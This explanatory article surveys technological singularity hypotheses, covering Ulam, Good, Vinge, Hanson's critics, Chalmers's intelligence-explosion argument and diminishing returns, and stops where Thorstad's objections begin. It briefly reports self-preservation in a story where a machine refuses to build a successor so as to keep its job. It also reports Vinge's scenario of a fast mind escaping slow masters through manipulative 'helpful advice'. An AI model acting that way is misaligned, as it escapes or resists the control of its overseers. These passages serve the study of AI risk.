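# Technological singularity hypotheses

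## What "singularity" means and where the idea came from

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast, or its results so strange, that earlier models of the world stop working. Most writers on the subject expect machines more intelligent than people to bring it about. A singularity hypothesis is any claim that technology will reach such a point. Some versions predict runaway speed and others predict unpredictability, and evidence for one version often doesn't support another.

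The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, who had helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Later writers have relied rather heavily on this sentence, though it offers little support. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, mentioned no intelligent machines and did not say which of the speakers used the word. The sentence directly follows von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. Ulam (1957) had also told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter about the first draft, that he wrote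 it in haste to meet a deadline.

Von Neumann had a related idea about machines, though he did not call it a singularity. In the late 1940s he began to study automata that build other automata. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his view that such machines have a critical size. Below that size, each automaton can only build something simpler than itself, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself.

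The statistician I. J. Good applied a similar idea to intelligence in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. AI systems would then design better AI systems, causing a rapid rise in machine intelligence that he called an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, revived the word "singularity". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his "first in-print fling" at the idea to an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave the idea the form in which most people encountered it. Vinge described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he expected technology to create minds more intelligent than people within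 thirty years. He thought this could happen through AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge also cited Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. The two earliest uses of the word therefore refer to different hypotheses.

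The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the subject to a much larger public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he used trends in computing to predict that the singularity would arrive in 2045. Academic work followed, including a long analysis of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010 and *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 essay collection edited by Amnon Eden and three others. In a report from the same period, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's idea as a question about how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

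### Two borrowed meanings

Mathematicians and physicists both use the word "singularity", and writers on technology have borrowed from both.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving well. The usual example is a function that becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Someone who applies this meaning to technology is claiming that the growth of some quantity, such as economic output or computing power, follows a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. Others can check this claim, at least in part, by measuring the quantity and comparing it with the curve.

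In physics, a singularity is a region of space-time, such as the centre of a black hole, where the known laws fail. The corresponding claim about technology is that at some point the rules people use to forecast events will stop applying, and nobody before that point can say much about what comes after it. This claim doesn't require any quantity to become infinite, or even to grow quickly.

Vinge had both the mathematical and the physical meanings of "singularity" in mind. In the slides for a 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) described the mathematical analogy as a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing need become infinite there. He described the physical analogy as a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable". This claim is weaker and much easier to defend than the one he made in a 1995 interview in *Wired* magazine. According to a record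 kept by Elon University, he said then that he used the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", does not fit either borrowing neatly. In the theory of complex numbers, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, it suggests wild behaviour more than speed, but he may well have meant only that the change would be fundamental.

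Critics object to the mathematical meaning because no physical quantity becomes infinite. In his 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg replies that this is a poor reason to dismiss a model. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain infinities, which physicists treat as marking the limits of the theories. Similarly, an infinity in a growth model probably means that some factor missing from the model will take over before the critical date. The model's plausibility depends on how well it fits the past and the present. This reply is fair, but it leaves believers in a singularity unable to predict from the equation alone how far growth will go before the missing factor intervenes.

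### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. The amounts can become enormous, but no date on the curve is special, because the doubling time never changes. Exponential growth by itself therefore contains no mathematical singularity.

Growth is super-exponential when it eventually overtakes every exponential and its growth rate rises without limit. Such growth can remain finite at every date. For example, the super-exponential function 2^(t²) equals 2^100 at t = 10, which is huge but finite. Hyperbolic growth is a more extreme kind of super-exponential growth. Its simplest form is C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the value passes every finite level.

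The exponential function 2^t and the hyperbolic function 1/(10 − t) make the contrast concrete.

| Time t | Value of 2^t | Its doubling time | Value of 1/(10 − t) | Time until it next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9.9 | about 955 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 9.9999 | about 1,024 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |

At t = 9.9, the exponential quantity is still almost a hundred times as large as the hyperbolic one, so an observer who compared only their sizes would mistake it for the runaway. Their doubling times distinguish them, because the exponential quantity always takes the same time to double, while each doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the one before. The hyperbolic function is undefined at t = 10, so any real quantity that had followed it must have left the curve earlier.

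### Nine senses and three schools

Writers on technology have added further meanings of their own. Sandberg found nine in the literature.

| Sense | What its users mean |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves, in a strong feedback loop |
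| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which AI succeeds humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both rewards and instability, until a crisis changes how the system works |
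| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops accelerating and begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time |

Some of these senses conflict. The forecaster Theodore Modis uses the word for an inflexion point, the moment when acceleration ends, while others use it for infinite progress, in which acceleration never ends. Sandberg could find few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. He also noted that Vinge's 1993 paper mixes several senses. Even writers who agree on a sense can disagree about whether the change would come to one small group or the whole economy, and about whether it would take as little time as a computer calculation, as long as a historical period, or something in between.

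Sandberg saw three main clusters in the list, an observation he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998 and to Yudkowsky in 2007. Yudkowsky's version, a short post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has become the standard one. He described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

- **Accelerating change.** Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, the change follows smooth curves, and people can therefore predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
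- **Prediction horizon.** Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will be far stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do. This is Vinge's school. Yudkowsky's own label for it is "event horizon", after the surface of a black hole from behind which no signal escapes.
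- **Intelligence explosion.** Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process rushes upward to superintelligence before physical limits stop it. Yudkowsky names Good and himself as advocates.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who takes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extends it past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. She accepts the strong form of accelerating change, but she must reject the strong prediction horizon because she is predicting events in a world shaped by superhuman minds. She must also reject the strong intelligence explosion, because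 designers who think at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than her curve predicts.

The prediction horizon can also occur without accelerating progress or an intelligence explosion. Suppose that technology has advanced slowly and steadily for a century, and that a laboratory then builds a single mind far cleverer than any person. This mind finds its own design as hard to improve as people find theirs. People might still be unable to predict what it would do next, much as a weaker player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997.

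An intelligence explosion also doesn't require accelerating change or a horizon beyond which people cannot predict. Progress might not accelerate at all in the centuries before the explosion, which might begin only when machines become able to design machines. People might also foresee the outcome without following the steps. For example, they might predict that the systems would improve until their chips and algorithms came close to physical limits, and then stop. Good leaned towards an explosion without a horizon. He imagined a machine docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea.

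Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, but he described a continuous exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is the accelerating-change sense of the word. A person could fully accept his description and still doubt that AI systems will set off an intelligence explosion or that forecasting will fail.

Assessing the schools also requires different kinds of evidence. Long records of population, output or invention are directly relevant to accelerating change. Sandberg judged that such records can probably neither support nor refute the other two schools, because both depend on what happens once a new kind of mind exists. Evidence about how AI systems improve is more useful for assessing an intelligence explosion.

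### What AI research consists of

Zhang and colleagues define the third school's main terms in relation to each other, with the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Recursive self-improvement is the feedback process in which AI helps build more capable AI, whether or not the gains accelerate.

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train a network by having computers adjust those values repeatedly until its outputs improve on some measure. The result depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms are the methods for designing the network, adjusting its values and using it after training. Data are what the network learns from, such as text, computer code, images, or scored records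 of its own attempts at a task. Computing power is the amount of calculation the developers can do, which depends on how many chips they have, how fast the chips are and how long they run.

These inputs can partly replace one another. If researchers find an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the calculation, they gain roughly as much as they would from doubling their chips. They find such algorithms by proposing changes, writing code, running experiments and comparing the results, and the experiments use computing power. An AI system might do some of this work, produce or grade training data, or help engineers design chips. Gains from better algorithms would arrive sooner than gains from better chips, because a laboratory can copy an algorithm to all its machines almost at once, while chips have to be manufactured.

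## Vinge's argument that prediction fails after superhuman intelligence

Vinge came to the idea that prediction would fail partly through his work as a novelist. In a 2001 interview quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought the problem already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

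The trouble novelists have writing about the future is weak evidence about the future itself. Readers want characters they can follow, and a writer might fail to invent a convincing superhuman character even if forecasters could say a lot about superhuman minds. Vinge gave a fuller argument ten years later in his paper for the NASA symposium.

### From animals to people to machines

The 1993 paper opens with four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. Vinge called work on networks and human-computer links "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

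Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, but the first three all depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall there would slow all three. He also knew how uncertain the hardware requirement was. At a Thinking Machines workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which might have put the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

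Vinge argued that superhuman minds would make progress much faster. Animals can adapt and invent, but often only as fast as natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine the consequences of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such imagined trials far faster still, and Vinge saw no reason why they would not use them to create even more intelligent machines, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He thought the new era would differ from the human past as radically as people differ from other animals.

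This comparison mixes a claim about speed with a claim about understanding, and Vinge's distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind helps separate them. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and over some years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that led to freedom. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for what it would experience as a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

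The distinction matters for prediction because outsiders could understand the conclusions of a sped-up human mind if they had enough time, while a strongly superhuman mind might work with concepts that people never form. Vinge imagined minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand, and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind.

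### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge believed that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

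Vinge's argument that competition rules out restraint is hard to reconcile with his claim that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If that claim is right, whoever builds the first one may gain nothing by it, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race for the final step. A weaker version of the argument can still hold, because each earlier step brings an advantage and competitors may not know which step is the last. Vinge expected the decisive event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. This is a good reason to expect restraint to be difficult, but it does not show that restraint is impossible. Later in the same paper, Vinge allowed that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

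### The thesis as premises and a conclusion

Vinge never set out the prediction-horizon thesis as a formal argument, but his texts support this reconstruction:

1. If technical progress continues, people will create minds much more capable than their own.
2. Those minds will then do most of the inventing and will shape events.
3. People cannot usefully forecast events that minds much more capable than theirs shape.
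4. Therefore, once such minds exist, people will be unable to forecast events usefully.

In the 2001 interview, Vinge said that the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable". He went from the second premise to the conclusion without stating the third, although nearly all of the argument depends on it. In 1993 he had supported the third premise by analogy with animals, which understand very little of what people do.

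None of the premises mentions speed. Vinge's expectation of a rapid runaway is therefore an additional claim, and it needs its own support.

### The exchange with Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson organized a useful early test of the argument, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list in September 1998. Most critics Vinge had encountered before doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. Hanson's commenters mostly accepted that this was possible, but disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

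The philosopher Max More and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford questioned the second premise. More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people, firms and machines, which would hold back its effect on the world. Benford expected those who raced ahead to still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge answered that those ahead would probably soon have their own infrastructure. The disagreement is mainly about how long the dependence would last, so it affects when the horizon would come more than whether it exists.

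Hanson focused on the third premise. Goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought, which weakens the common claim that we would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand us. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of ideas, and narrow ones, which can't. People are already general systems. A more capable mind might therefore have ideas that take us a long time to learn, without having ideas that nobody could explain to us. Groups of people also manage systems too complex for any one member to understand. Hanson thought the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, but he saw no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible.

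Vinge's animal analogy supports his argument less than he intended. In a post included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney points out that insects do predict people in the ways that matter to them. A butterfly treats any large moving animal as a threat, and this crude model works well enough when the animal is a person with a net. Lice and cockroaches have thrived around people without any idea of what people are thinking. Finney concluded that people might predict some aspects of superhuman behaviour while understanding almost nothing of the thoughts behind it.

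The commentators offered several candidates for such predictions:

- **Physical and mathematical limits.** Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, observed that cleverness does not remove constraints such as the apparent impossibility of signalling faster than light. Researchers can also discover new limits from old knowledge. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.
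- **Economics and selection.** If many independent agents compete, those that gather resources and spread will tend to outnumber those that don't, whatever they think about. Nick Bostrom expected superintelligence to expand into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought that economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing agents predictable.
- **Goals.** Bostrom added that people will create the first superintelligences and may be able to choose their values. A forecaster who knew those values could predict roughly where the world would end up without being able to follow the steps.

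A weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict very confidently that it will win, because the player knows that Deep Blue's goal is to win. Knowing a capable mind's aims can make outcomes easier to forecast even as its methods become harder to follow. This helps only if people do know the aims. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would share its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, but a forecast based on those values is not very reliable because it assumes they made no such mistake.

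Bostrom also noted that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, as the strong thesis claims, they would have no reason to try to bring it about in one way rather than another, because they could not tell which present actions would lead to a better result.

### How much of the thesis survives

Hanson claimed that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. Vinge admitted in reply that he had no "killer argument" against this, only a contrary intuition. He reduced his position to what he called the mild form of his claim, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued progress and would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. He had also come to find a tamer picture of superhumans more plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of the mind is no deeper than a person's, but it has extraordinarily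 good intuition because vast unconscious machinery supplies it with suggestions.

Vinge's argument has a better defence than the one he gave Hanson. Physical limits rule out some futures, but those that remain may differ in everything people care about, including whether any people are alive. A forecaster can infer very little about next century's politics from the fact that nothing travels faster than light. Economic and selection arguments could support more specific predictions, but they normally depend on agents staying distinct and having fairly stable interests. Minds that copy, merge and divide themselves might not meet those conditions. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and he thought this might be the most important issue for anyone hoping for a good long-run outcome. Without an answer, a forecaster can predict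 that whatever spreads best will become common, but not what that will be.

This defence has limits too. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, remarked that companies already merge, split and pool knowledge that no single person holds, yet economists can still describe them. He half-seriously concluded that the singularity had already happened.

Physical limits alone are enough to refute the claim in Vinge's *Wired* interview that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable". The third premise holds for details such as which inventions superhuman minds would make, how they would organise themselves and what they would do next. It does not hold for broad constraints, or for outcomes when people know the minds' aims well. The mild form survives intact. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that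 most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable after a billion years of improvement, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

Hanson read Vinge's comparison with evolution as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century but the rate of economic growth had not changed much. Finney replied that computers might begin to matter only above some threshold, and that they still added little to humanity's total brainpower. Hanson granted that this was possible, but estimated that if computing power kept growing at its existing rate and came to dominate the economy, output would double perhaps every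 two years. He was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Vinge did not offer a worked-out model. By 16 September Hanson had given up, saying that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

Three days later, Vinge explained why he still preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He agreed that people who became superhuman themselves would experience something more like a horizon, which recedes as the traveller advances. But he objected that the word implies the traveller remains the same throughout. A child develops from a four-cell embryo, and Vinge thought it odd to describe the child as an embryo that had merely moved along. The limit on prediction therefore depends on who is forecasting, and it applies most clearly to people who stay as they are.

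### Soft takeoff, hard takeoff and no takeoff

In his 2005 talk Vinge distinguished between a soft and a hard takeoff. In a soft takeoff the transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff it takes perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which would resemble an earthquake or an avalanche more than a social change. A hard takeoff might follow from an innocent experiment or come at the height of a military arms race. To improve the chances of a soft takeoff, he favoured open research on intelligence amplification, which might let people keep up with events. He conceded a friend's objection that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and might make worse gods than machines designed from scratch.

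The two cases have different consequences for forecasting. In a soft takeoff, people can watch early superhuman systems and correct their expectations, so the distance ahead that they can predict shrinks gradually. Vinge wrote in 1998 that speculation about superhumans would be a matter of life and death in that case, which makes sense only if such speculation can sometimes be right.

He also took seriously the possibility that nothing of the kind would happen. "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" is the title of a talk he gave for the Long Now Foundation in 2007, but he had been describing the symptoms of failure since 1993. At that time he suggested that hardware improvement might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. By 1998 he thought software the likelier obstacle, and he proposed a law, half in jest, called "Murphy's Counterpoint to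 Moore's Law". It states that the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

E = k log H

If hardware power (H) doubles every two years, what computers can do (E) rises by the same fixed amount every two years. A thousandfold improvement in hardware, about ten doublings, would add only ten such increments. Vinge stressed that he was not claiming the law was true and had not said how to measure E. He still ranked failure to manage software complexity as the second most likely future, behind a very hard takeoff from huge numbers of small networked devices.

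### The forecast in December 2026

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but in the body he wrote that they would create it in that time. Nobody had created it when the thirty years ended in March 2023, so the stronger forecast was wrong. The weaker one is hard to judge, because nobody can show that the means existed until somebody uses them successfully. In the abstract's next sentence, Vinge predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards, which has not happened either.

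Vinge's other formulation allows more time. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated these dates in 2010. The event did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

Whether the singularity has already occurred depends on the standard for superhuman intelligence. Vinge remarked in 2005 that humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, and by that measure the singularity is very old. In 2010 he described creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", which is closer to what his argument requires. As of December 2026, no AI system meets that standard, although the best ones outperform nearly everyone at some mathematical and programming tasks.

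Evidence for the symptoms he told people to watch for is mixed. Machines have taken over parts of higher-level jobs, as he expected, but the lasting mass unemployment he also expected has not arrived. Computing power did not level off in the way his 1993 failure scenario required. In 1998 he said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if engineers went on building large systems by deterministic software engineering, but that a turn to non-deterministic methods resembling biology would suggest the singularity was coming. Modern AI developers have made that turn by training neural networks rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. This counts against the particular failure he feared, though training methods can run into limits of their own.

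Vinge's claim that prediction fails after superhuman intelligence remains untested, because minds much more capable than people do not yet shape events. Forecasters disagree widely about AI in 2026, but they are still trying to predict a world in which people make most important decisions.

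## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from I. J. Good, who introduced it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mostly about how the brain stores and recalls meaning. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything else.

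His definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but not that it can design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing step. A better designer than people can design something more intelligent than the best machine people could design. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine they could design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, as long as each rise in intelligence brings a rise in design ability.

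The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit. Good also didn't say how large each gain must be. Even an endless series of machines, each better than the last, might never get far beyond the first, so the argument needs the gains to stay large enough.

Good defended the step from human-level machines to better ones. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the money. He gave no evidence for the factor of two. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the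 twentieth century. That forecast failed, which suggests that he underestimated the difficulty of building the first machine, but the failure doesn't affect his reasoning about what would happen afterwards.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

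1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, the arrival of AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, the arrival of AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows a much slower process than most people would expect from the word "explosion". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

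The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. Writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he complained that Chalmers refused to define the three levels and attached "absent defeaters" to every line. The published paper defines the levels, although the comparison with a mouse is hard to turn into a measurement. It also limits what counts as a defeater. Chalmers noted that the conclusion would be almost trivial if the term covered anything that might prevent a singularity. A natural limit on intelligence does not count as a defeater, so the argument is wrong if such a limit lies just above the human level.

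**Human-level AI.** Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a machine could behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

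**From AI to AI+.** Chalmers based this premise on extendible methods, which are ways of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not make people's children more intelligent. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain on a computer, may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. The premise is therefore fairly strong for modern AI, which developers build this way. But a method that people can extend once may not extend fifty times, and the last step of the argument needs many extensions.

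**From AI+ to AI++.** This step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Write I(x) for the intelligence of a system x, and D(x) for the intelligence of the most intelligent system that x can create. The thesis then states that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

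D(a)/D(b) ≥ I(a)/I(b)

Suppose that people have an intelligence of 100 and can build a machine with an intelligence of 110. The machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are, so by the thesis it can build one with an intelligence of at least 121 (1.1 × 110). That machine can build one with at least 133.1, and so on. After 49 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as people, and Chalmers suggested a hundredfold increase as a possible threshold for AI++.

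The thesis implies growth only if there is a first gain. If people could build only machines with an intelligence of 100, the ratio would stay at 1 and intelligence would not grow. Chalmers also recognised that the thesis might not hold for every possible system or at every level. He therefore offered a weaker version, in which it holds for one class of systems and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. This version is easier to defend, but someone still has to show that the returns last that long.

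The argument also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers restated it for any ability, such as programming skill, that increases a system's power to create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities would then rise to the extent that they correlate with it. He thought such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy. How closely these abilities correlate in machines is an empirical question, and their correlation in people may be a poor guide.

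Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the obstacle most likely to prevent an explosion. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might decline to create successors, perhaps because they saw that successors were not in their interests. Good had already come across this last idea in a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not stop the research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

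### How repeated improvement can level off

Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this case with two others, all starting from an intelligence of 100.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the previous one | The gain is 10% divided by the generation number |
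|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | about 11,700 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

When the gains halve each generation, every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none reaches 122. Good's reasoning holds at every step, and there is still no explosion. When the gain is 10% divided by the generation number, intelligence has no ceiling but takes more than 600 generations to double, so the absence of a limit is not enough to produce an explosion.

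Some existing AI methods level off in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues cite Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but stops improving them after a few rounds. They also note that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback. In these loops, however, the system that makes the improvements stays the same. Zhang and colleagues call this weak self-improvement and reserve "strong" for systems that become better at improving themselves, which they argue no deployed system has convincingly done. The failure of weak loops gives reason for caution about systems that judge their own work, but it does not directly test the proportionality thesis, which concerns successive designers of increasing ability.

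### Faster thought, better thought and more thinkers

"Explosion" can mean an increase in the speed of thought, its quality or the number of thinkers. Suppose a laboratory has one AI system that does research as well as an able human scientist. Chips ten times faster would let it do ten years of thinking in one. Ten times as many chips would let the laboratory run ten copies. Neither change would give the system ideas beyond such a scientist, although both might produce discoveries much sooner. The ten copies would probably achieve less than one fast system, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results.

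Chalmers treated the speed of thought as independent of intelligence. A speed explosion could occur if AI systems designed the processors they ran on, since each faster generation would finish the next design sooner. He credited the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with this idea, and with the idea of a rapidly growing population of AI researchers. In principle, either the speedup or the population growth could happen without any improvement in the quality of thought.

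In one of his replies, Chalmers argued that even if returns to intelligence diminish, a limited rise in intelligence and a large rise in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. That may well be true, but he had already stipulated that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. A very fast AI+ might transform science without being AI++, so he was defending a different conclusion from the one he set out to prove.

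Many recent mathematical models also leave out the quality of thought. Ord observes that they often measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI workers on the same chips, which he calls a "labour explosion". He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Evidence that a laboratory can run a million AI researchers would therefore support a labour explosion without showing that any of them could design a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

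### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most thorough attack on the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He raised five objections to the claim that self-improving AI will then grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Chalmers wrote too early to answer these objections directly, but he had anticipated several, and Ord's later work bears on others.

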